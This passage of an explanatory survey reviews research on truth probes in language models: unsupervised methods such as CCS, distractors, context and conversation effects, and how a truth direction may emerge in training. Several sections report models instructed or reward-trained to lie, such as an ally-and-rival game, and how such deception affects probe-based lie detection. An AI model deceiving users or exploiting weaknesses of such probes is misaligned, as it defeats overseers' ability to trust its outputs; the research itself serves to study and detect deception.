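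In the first experiment, the contrast pairs were about whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. In Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected. On a dataset where the model had to choose the topic of a text, Chinchilla's PCA and k-means probes still found the right answer, because the topic choice was more prominent than the random word.

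A more realistic test used a character's opinion as the distraction. Each prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". All three unsupervised methods learned Alice's opinion in Chinchilla, and mostly did so in T5-11B too. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might only detect whether the "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text, rather than represent Alice's belief.

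In the third experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion from examples in the prompt. Alice classified texts by topic but always answered wrongly about companies because she opposes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate, and so did the probes in T5-FLAN-XXL. A matching word cannot explain the CCS result, because Alice had not yet given her answer. This result is better evidence of a simulated opinion than the result of the second experiment, but it comes from one model and depends on the probes' random starting point.

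The researchers also varied the instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt asked for a literal interpretation of each question, whether or not it also had a careful "Professor Smith" give the answers. The effect was less systematic in the T5 models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a detector of knowledge should not depend on such details of the prompt. But an instruction to avoid myths could change how the model evaluates an answer to a trick question, so the change in accuracy may come partly from the model's representations rather than the method.

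### Why a shared word can mislead the search

The effect of "Banana" on the methods is surprising because the word appears in both texts of a pair, so its effect should cancel when their activations are compared. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as whether a text contains both "Yes" and "Banana", and a combination like this differs between the two texts.

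Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, ignoring everything the two texts share. The first is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The second is 3 if the text combines "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed", and −3 otherwise.

| Right answer | Added word | "Yes" version | "No" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Banana | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |
| No | Banana | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| Yes | Shed | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) |
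| No | Shed | (−1, −3) | (1, 3) |

The "Yes" and "No" activations both average (0, 0), so normalization changes nothing. Both numbers change sign between the two versions of every question, so a probe along either one is perfectly consistent. With w = (1, 0), the probe's probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is 0.07. With w = (0, 1), they are 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss is 0.002. CCS would therefore find the second direction, which encodes the random word, and so would PCA, because the differences vary most along it.

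Laurito and colleagues' remedy, cluster normalization, starts by averaging the two activations in each pair. This mostly cancels the features on which the two texts differ, including truth, and preserves those they share, including the presence of the word "Banana". The method then groups pairs with similar averages and normalizes each group separately. In the example, the "Yes" activations in the Banana group average (0, 3). Subtracting this leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so only the truth feature remains.

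This works because "Banana" is unrelated to the right answer. If "Yes" were right for every Banana question and wrong for every Shed question, the Banana group's average would be (1, 3), and subtracting it would remove truth as well. The method can therefore remove distractors that are unrelated to the answer, but not ones that are closely correlated with it.

Laurito and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

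| Distractor | Method | Accuracy, standard normalization | Accuracy, cluster normalization | Accuracy, logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Clustering helped a great deal with random words, and results were similar in five other models. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but not PCA. Laurito and colleagues found Alice's opinion less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had, and they could not reproduce the result about her implied opinion in any of the three models they tested. The evidence that unsupervised probes pick up a character's beliefs is therefore weaker than the evidence that they pick up prominent words.

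Cluster normalization didn't reduce the effect of the prompt's wording. On a set of claims that includes common misconceptions, average CCS accuracy was 0.66 with the plain prompt, 0.73 with the literal instructions and 0.76 with Professor Smith. With clustering, the scores were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.76. Laurito and colleagues attribute this to a change in the knowledge the model represents. But logistic regression with labels scored 0.81 under all three prompts, so the activations contained about as much linearly readable information about truth each time. The instructions may only have made that information more prominent, and so easier to find without labels.

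### How much the consistency loss contributes

If CCS works because truth is logically consistent, then a method that ignores consistency should do worse. Burns and colleagues found that PCA on the differences between paired activations had an average accuracy of 70.1%, only slightly below the 71.2% of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out how small this gap is. Emmons concluded that the accuracy of CCS comes mostly from the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would.

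However, PCA on these differences does not ignore consistency. Laurito and colleagues show this with a short calculation. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction. After normalization both average zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

Here Var is the variance and E the average over questions. The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA picks the direction with the largest total, so it favors much the same directions as CCS. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that consistency doesn't matter.

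A more direct test is to remove parts of the loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, did this for Llama-2-7B on five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy was about 96% with the full loss, 94% with the confidence loss alone and 65% with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss does badly alone because the activations barely vary along many directions. Every score on such a direction is close to zero and every probability close to 0.5, so the probabilities sum to about one whatever the question is. The confidence loss favours directions with large variation, whether or not they are related to truth.

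Schouten and Bloem therefore looked for directions on which the two scores in a pair cancel but vary widely between questions. They could solve for these directly, without a random starting point, and get a ranked list of directions instead of just one. Their method was about as accurate as CCS wherever CCS gave stable results.

The ranked list also helped to explain why CCS did poorly on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, where its accuracy ranged from 51% to 68% depending on the starting point. The top direction on the new method's list separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones, such as "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. So the model represented the answer, but the pairs also differed in sentiment, which was more prominent.

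Several probes can also meet the CCS criteria equally well. Farquhar and colleagues cite Fabien Roger, who constructed multiple probes with low loss and high accuracy. Repeating the search on UnifiedQA, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, yields at least 20 probes with similar accuracy. These probes may each capture part of the same truth signal rather than 20 separate ones, since removing just the mean-difference direction from the same activations reduces the accuracy of new probes to chance. Even so, finding a direction with CCS is not the same as finding the model's one belief state.

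### Stability when statements are reversed

A probe that detects belief should also give compatible answers when a statement is reworded as its opposite. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested this on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, such as "Feminists advocate equality" with a hostile opposite, added "Yes" and "No" to each, and trained CCS probes on the results.

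Their contradiction index measures how far a probe agrees with both statements or rejects both. If p_safe and p_harm are a probe's probabilities for the two "Yes" versions, and q_safe and q_harm those for the "No" versions, the index is

p_safe × p_harm + q_safe × q_harm

The index is 0 when the probe gives one statement a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, and 0.5 when every probability is 0.5. In the larger models, the median index was 0.41 across layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy. A probe that gave the two statements probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.42, so even the accurate probes typically gave probabilities only moderately far from 0.5.

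Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, while switching between pairs built with "not" and a mixture that included reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. This shows that the probes were responding to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word. Models trained to follow instructions gave steadier results than their base versions. But harmful and safe statements differ in social acceptability as well as in truth, so the experiment cannot show whether the probes found beliefs about facts or a feature for what is acceptable to say.

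### Successors and harder tests

Newer methods can work without a direction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It was 77% accurate on school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for CCS at its best layer, and 91% accurate on TruthfulQA, compared with 63%. Because the method uses a model's predictions and not its activations, it provides no direction to examine as a possible belief state.

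Prominent distractors also affect more recent methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several alternatives, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, changed one solution in each pair, chosen at random, and tested whether the methods could identify the correct one. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Combining many PCA directions avoided this, but none of the methods was reliable in every test.

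Real data can also lack the balance that CCS relies on. If every solution in the training set is correct, the average "Yes" activation contains the effect of truth, and normalization removes it. CCS and PCA did much worse in this case, but they did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, which this explanation cannot account for. In another test, the researchers trained probes to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, using data that was at least 99% safe. No method trained on this data had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labeled number comparisons reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, though only 0.67 in the 8B model. Number comparisons have almost nothing in common with malicious commands, so the result for the larger model is also evidence for a broad signal about whether an answer is right.

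Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, all the unsupervised methods gave the political claims scores about as extreme as those for the mathematics. The confidence loss pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes sense for "Are cats mammals?" but not for value judgments, and a probe trained this way cannot be trusted to indicate when a model has no belief. Without labels, researchers would struggle to notice any of these failures.

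The most favorable evidence comes from models with a known gap between what they represent and what they output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) used models that had learned to give untruthful answers in certain contexts. In the middle layers, probes trained on truthful examples, with or without labels, also worked on untruthful ones. This is compatible with the Alice experiments, in which Farquhar and colleagues put her opinion in the probes' training data, so it could become the most prominent difference between the texts in a pair. Training only on truthful examples does not introduce such a competing difference.

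## Context, instructions and other speakers' opinions

Most of the experiments so far tested probes on statements with little or no text before them. In ordinary use, statements follow a document, an instruction or a long exchange with a user. A probe's score could then depend on whether the model represents the statement as true, on what the preceding text implies, or on which answer the user expects. The Alice experiments showed that unsupervised probes can detect a character's opinion, and probes fitted with labels have the same problem.

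A belief should depend on context to some extent. If a prompt contains a report that a museum has moved from Bonn to Cologne, a model that believes the report should become less confident that the museum is in Bonn. Ana's belief about the bakery would likewise change if she saw a new sign on its door. It should not change because someone beside her is talking about whales, or because a friend wants the bakery to be open.

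A probe's response to false text is harder to interpret. Bao and colleagues point out that it is acceptable for a model to follow a false passage when its task is to report what the passage supports, but not when its task is to state facts. If a probe's score shifts to agree with a false passage, the model may have formed a belief from bad evidence, or the probe may detect only what the passage implies.

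### Relevant and irrelevant premises

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tests how probes respond to a premise placed before a hypothesis. For example, the premise "December is during the winter for New York" supports the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December. The prompt labels each sentence "correct" or "incorrect", so a premise can be denied without rewording it. The probes read the activation at the full stop after that word, in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and two versions of OLMo-7B.

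Schouten and colleagues distinguished three kinds of belief by how they depend on the premise. A prior belief does not depend on it. A conditional belief is based on what the prompt says about the premise, so calling a supporting premise correct should raise the hypothesis's probability, and calling it incorrect should not. A marginal belief is based on the model's own opinion of the premise, so it should be the same whether the prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect. They count both conditional and marginal beliefs as legitimate.

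No kind of belief should respond to irrelevant text. To measure this, they compared the shift that an irrelevant sentence causes with the shift that a relevant one causes:

error = |p(h; irrelevant) − p(h)| / |p(h; relevant) − p(h)|

Here p(h) is the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone, and the other terms are its probabilities after each kind of premise. An error of 0 is ideal, and an error of 1 means that irrelevant text changes the probe's probability as much as relevant text does. The table gives results for logistic-regression probes at layer 14 of Llama-2-7B, on hypotheses from school science questions.

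| Measurement | Probe fitted without premises | Probe fitted with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supported hypothesis, premise called correct | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Supported hypothesis, premise called incorrect | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| All hypotheses, no premise | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Contradicted hypothesis, premise called incorrect | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Contradicted hypothesis, premise called correct | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Error for a premise of random letters | 0.89 | 0.43 |
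| Error for an unrelated premise | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The probes, even the one trained without premises, gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that the premises supported and lower probabilities to those they contradicted. Schouten and colleagues found no accurate probe at any layer that ignored the premises, which suggests that Llama-2-7B doesn't store a prior estimate of a hypothesis's truth entirely separately from the information in the text.

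The errors for irrelevant text are large. For the probe fitted without premises, random letters had almost as much effect as a relevant sentence. The result for unrelated premises is weaker evidence of error, because the science dataset's compilers had ranked those sentences as possibly relevant, and some may bear on the answer. This cannot explain the effect of random letters, although the measure counts movement in either direction and so includes noise.

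A clearer fault appeared with a second dataset, of statements about pictures the model could not see. In a typical example, the premise was that four children were playing in water and the hypothesis was that the children were wet. The most accurate logistic-regression probe fitted without premises gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.67 when the prompt marked the premise as correct and 0.75 when it marked the premise as incorrect. Neither a conditional nor a marginal belief should rise when the supporting premise is marked as incorrect. The wording of a hypothesis in this dataset often predicts its label, and Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe had partly learned those patterns.

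They conclude that the models showed only limited coherence, and that calling these probe readings beliefs would misdescribe what the models do. They accept that the probes could be at fault, though they found limited coherence with several fitting methods. They also moved the representations of premises along the probe directions to test for causal effects.

Context can change the truth direction itself as well as a statement's position along it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without documents in the context in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in middle layers. A document that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the direction more than one that agreed with it. But each direction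 is the difference between the model's activations when it has to support a claim and when it has to refute it, so the angle may partly reflect how the model prepares those two replies.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted probes to yes-or-no questions in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They appended each possible answer to a question as though the model had given it, and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". Their summary measure, the margin, is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other answer, summed over all questions. A negative margin means that the other answers scored higher in total.

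Lampinen and colleagues first tested their probe on a conversation in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model starts giving wrong answers. Within three exchanges, the probe scored wrong answers to basic science questions above factual ones. The researchers suspected that it was tracking whether an answer was appropriate in the conversation, which normally coincides with whether it is factual. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the fitting data, so that a new probe would have to score factual answers high in both settings.

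They then replayed two scripted conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both cases, the margin stayed roughly the same on basic science questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

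| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The reversal on chakras is the better evidence, because there is no agreed answer to whether a model has conscious experiences, and the researchers' "factual" label for that question is open to dispute. The change was smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one.

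New evidence cannot explain the change, because a transcript in which the model claims to be a god gives a lot of information about the character it is playing but none about whether chakras exist. In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Two science-fiction stories, one about a civilization inside the sun and one about a language model becoming conscious, had much weaker effects. When a final exchange made the model criticize its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved part of the way back.

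Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change of belief, with the activations reorganizing to fit the model's current role. Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation involves a separate agent could account for a reversal between conversations. It fits poorly with a reversal at every turn of an argument, unless each turn also involves a new agent.

Characters do not always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested probes on false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". A system prompt was enough to make the model adopt the character's identity in every test. But on the probes, these claims scored as only slightly more true than false claims the character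 would have rejected.

Sturgeon and colleagues scaled scores so that the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. That training raised the scores of false claims denying or excusing historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the fine-tuned characters defended their false beliefs 14% of the time, and the misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

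Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's apparent answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored complete statements in the user's message. The speaker alone does not account for the difference between their results, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with statements in the model's own message. The two studies also used different models and kinds of prompt. Role-play can evidently change what a model says without changing a truth probe's scores much. Sturgeon and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that the reversals in Gemma 3 happen in every model.

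### When a user pushes back

Users' opinions affect answers more directly. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 200 trivia questions and then varied the user's reply. When the user only repeated the question, none of the model's wrong answers became right. When the user said the answer was wrong and gave the right one, 65 wrong answers became right, compared with 57 when the user gave the right answer without saying the model was wrong. When the user simply stated a plausible wrong answer, 77 right answers became wrong.

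Tran fitted a probe to separate the model's right first answers from its wrong ones and kept the probe unchanged for later turns. On the 81 questions that the model got wrong twice, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 after the user repeated the question. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

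This result alone is compatible with belief, since a belief detector should give a sincere mistake a high score. But repeating a question gives no evidence that the first answer was right, so it should not strengthen a belief. The model may be more confident in an answer that now appears in the transcript. On questions left out of the probe's fitting data, the rise was 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold up in four other models.

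### Where in the conversation the probe looks

A probe can also fail because the relevant information is no longer at the token it reads. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) converted 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant makes the claim. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, probes fitted to plain statements worked well on conversations that ended with the claim. Both these probes and probes fitted to short conversations worked very poorly when more conversation followed the claim.

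The probes always read the last token, and after small talk the activation there may contain little about a claim made several sentences earlier. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested this by ending every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. Probes trained on short conversations then transferred much better to long ones. A phrase asking the model to count letters helped too, but less, so part of the benefit came from giving all the conversations the same ending.

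The question about lies may also prompt the model to compute a verdict that it otherwise would not. Poulis and colleagues found something similar when they asked for a verdict on single statements. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before fitting, which a monitor watching one new conversation could not do.

### Instructions to lie

When a model is told to lie, the answer it is supposed to give no longer matches the truth of the statement. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. On affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's labels matched the facts 97% of the time under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Other models followed the deceptive instruction less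 often, and Mistral-7B still gave the right label 92% of the time.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, linear probes could predict the label the model had been told to give, whichever of the three instructions it received. Long and colleagues infer that the models keep their factual signal and reverse the answer in later layers. The probes cannot establish this, because the researchers fitted a separate one for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the required label is "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one, so a probe could predict it accurately either by detecting truth and reversing the weights or by detecting the answer the model is about to give.

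Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the features under the deceptive instruction differed sharply from those under the truthful one in layers 10 to 16, while the truthful and neutral instructions gave nearly the same features. The difference could reflect a change in how the model represents the statement's truth, or only that the model is representing an instruction to be dishonest. They did not edit the features to see which ones affect the answer.

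### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates this problem in a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should give the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The model answers with a letter, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed by predicting one fixed output symbol.

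| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe using only the ally trials, since the model should be honest on those. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial, so a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would be fitted to the same activations and labels and come out identical. The researcher therefore couldn't tell from the fitting data which of the two the probe measures.

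On rival trials, the two interpretations lead to opposite AUROCs. Let s be the probe's score, T₁ a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and T₀ one whose true bit is 0. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so the probe's AUROC for truth is

P(s(T₁) > s(T₀)) + ½ P(s(T₁) = s(T₀))

For the prescribed answer, T₀ is the trial with label 1, and T₁ is the trial with label 0. The AUROC is then

P(s(T₀) > s(T₁)) + ½ P(s(T₁) = s(T₀))

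Either one score is higher or they tie, so the probabilities in the two lines add up to 1. For example, suppose a probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials whose true bit is 1, and scores of 0.5 and 0.9 to two whose true bit is 0. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order for truth, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is therefore a nearly perfect detector of the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 0.994.

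Jayabahu obtained that figure at the last layer of Gemma-2-9B, after training that rewarded the model for lying to rivals. Probes fitted to both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The table lists last-layer results for other models.

| Model | Source of the behavior | Rivals told a falsehood | AUROC for truth on rival trials, probe fitted to allies only | Same, probe fitted to allies and rivals |
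|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward, average of three training runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction in the prompt | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction in the prompt | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, but learned to give rivals one fixed answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The true bit was still linearly readable in these models trained to deceive, so an AUROC near 0 does not necessarily mean that such a model has hidden or lost the truth. A linear probe could not have computed the true bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone, because no weighted sum of those two gives it in all four rows of the game's table.

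The equation for dishonest prompts in the section on topics and tasks also describes this game, with c equal to +1 for allies and −1 for rivals. As with negation, a mean-difference probe fitted to allies ranks rival trials in reverse wherever Q, the part that depends on the user, is longer than G, the part that tracks truth. In the models where the reversal occurred, the ally-only probes ranked rival trials perfectly at earlier layers and in reverse only at later ones, whereas with negation the reversal came early and then disappeared. We would expect the reversal to come late in this game if Q reflects the answer the model is about to give.

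Jayabahu also found that validation on honest trials can't resolve the ambiguity. When Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to deceive rivals, two probes fitted under different wordings of the prompt both classified new ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

The probe fitted to both settings scored perfectly, but it had about twice as many fitting examples as the ally-only probe, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only find a retained copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to deceive rivals, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the inferred bit. But no model in this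 version lied to rivals reliably, so the experiment does not show that a computed belief survives consistent lying.

### Failures that a new probe can repair

If a probe fails in a new context but a better-fitted probe succeeds on the same activations, the fitting procedure caused the failure. Jayabahu's ally-only probes are the clearest case. The same may be true of Ying and colleagues' factual probes on expectation-inverted lies, since a dishonest prompt separates the facts from the requested answer just as the rival does. The failures on longer conversations are similar, but fixing them involved changing the prompt as well as the probe. Long and colleagues' results are not evidence for or against belief, because their labels followed the instructed answer.

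The strongest evidence against reading these directions as beliefs comes from experiments in which researchers had already tried to make the probes handle context correctly. Schouten and colleagues' probes still responded to random letters even when fitted on prompts with premises, so the direction they found does not behave coherently, at least in these older 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Lampinen and colleagues' probe had to ignore the opposite-day instruction, yet it still reversed on the topic of chakras, which counts against treating its direction as Gemma 3's settled opinion about the world.

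Neither result rules out a stable belief elsewhere in the activations. Opposite-day examples remove the part of a direction that reverses on opposite day, but they may not remove a part that reverses when the model plays a guru. One way to help test for a stable belief would be to fit a probe to activations from many roles, with the same factual labels throughout, and then test it on a new role. If the probe's scores on chakras stayed the same while the model's answers changed, the model would be representing the facts separately from its role. If every such probe failed on new roles, it would be much harder to argue that the model has one belief state across roles.

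## How a truth direction can arise in training

Language models learn from text that is not labeled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that accurate representations can help a model predict text. This is a general reason to expect models to represent truth in some way, but it does not explain how training would produce such a representation.

Some writers are right more often than others, so a model might learn to tell them apart. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested that models group truthful sources by shared features, such as a formal style, and represent which group the current text belongs to. They asked Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA, the questions in TruthfulQA. A probe fitted to its activations before it answered predicted moderately better than chance whether the answer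 would be truthful. No answer existed yet, so the probe must have picked up something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

Fine-tuning on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, unrelated ones from 39% to 74%. Joshi and colleagues took this as evidence of a shared signal that controls truthfulness across topics. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned to say "no" more often. On a different set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

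### Why earlier statements help to predict later ones

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that does not depend on stylistic cues. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the earth is flat.

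The supporting evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled each event's factuality. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is weak because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report on a canceled concert could contain several "false" events.

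An invented example shows what a model could gain if the hypothesis is right. Suppose each text names the capital of France and then the capital of Japan. Half the texts come from reliable authors, who get both right, and half from unreliable authors, who pick each answer at random from the same eight cities. The model's training loss on each word is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave that word.

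| How the model predicts the capital of Japan | Probability of "Tokyo" if the text gave Paris as France's capital | Probability of "Tokyo" if it gave another city | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the claim about France | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.22 bits |
| Uses it to judge the author | 0.90 | 0.125 | 1.72 bits |

The 0.56 is the reliable half of the texts plus one-eighth of the unreliable half. If the text gave Paris, the author is reliable with probability 8/9, and "Tokyo" becomes much more likely. If it gave another city, the author must be unreliable, and the model's best prediction is one-eighth for each of the eight cities. If the model could identify the kind of author with certainty, its loss would be 1.5 bits.

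Ravfogel and colleagues derived the general result. If a fraction ρ of texts is reliable, then as the number of possible answers grows, the gain from knowing whether a text is reliable approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the texts are reliable and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

### How a one-layer model computes the signal

The researchers then trained small transformers on artificial texts of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. "Correct" means only that the attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data.

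The simplest of these models has one layer, no feed-forward step and an attention step that averages contributions from the tokens so far. After training, the contribution of "France" is roughly the vector for its memorized capital minus the vector for France. The contribution of "Paris" is the vector for its memorized country minus the vector for Paris. If the text pairs them, everything cancels:

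(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

If the text pairs France with Rome, nothing cancels:

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

A false pair therefore leaves a longer vector than a true one, but a linear probe cannot detect length directly. The model's normalization step divides each vector by its length, which makes the difference detectable. Suppose the vector at the attribute also contains a 1 for the token itself and a 1 that marks its position. Attention averages over two tokens, so each of the four leftover parts in the false case has size ½.

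| Text | Squared length | Position marker before normalization | Position marker after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |
| France Rome | 1 + 1 + 4 × (½)² = 3 | 1 | 1/√3 = 0.58 |

After normalization, a probe that reads only the position marker can separate true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe could do this in their model without normalization. The rescaling also affects predictions. If the earlier pair is true, it magnifies the model's score for "Tokyo" after "Japan". If the earlier pair is false, "Paris" and "Tokyo" get equal scores and the model spreads its probability more widely.

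### Memorizing first, then separating

The researchers also trained a version in which every part of the model could change, using 512 subjects and texts that were 99% reliable. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches and predicted the memorized attribute with near certainty, even after a false pair. A linear probe could not separate true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorized attribute after a false pair.

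This order makes sense because a model must memorize France's capital before it can detect that a text gives the wrong one. The separation appeared later when reliable texts were more common, as one would expect when the gain is smaller, but it still appeared when 99.9% of texts were reliable. It never appeared in this version when every text was reliable.

Transformers with two, five and nine layers went through the same phases when trained on pairs of ordinary factual sentences. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that the mechanism would produce a direction that works across topics.

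### Checks in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete sentences about the languages people speak, each preceded by either true or false sentences of the same kind. The correct language was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model could also produce this result by copying the pattern of wrong answers, without any general signal for truth.

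They also examined copies of the open model Pythia-6.9B saved at many points in training. They gave each copy four factual statements in a row and measured how often it completed the last one correctly, how much less certain its prediction became when the earlier statements were false, and how well a probe could tell true contexts from false ones.

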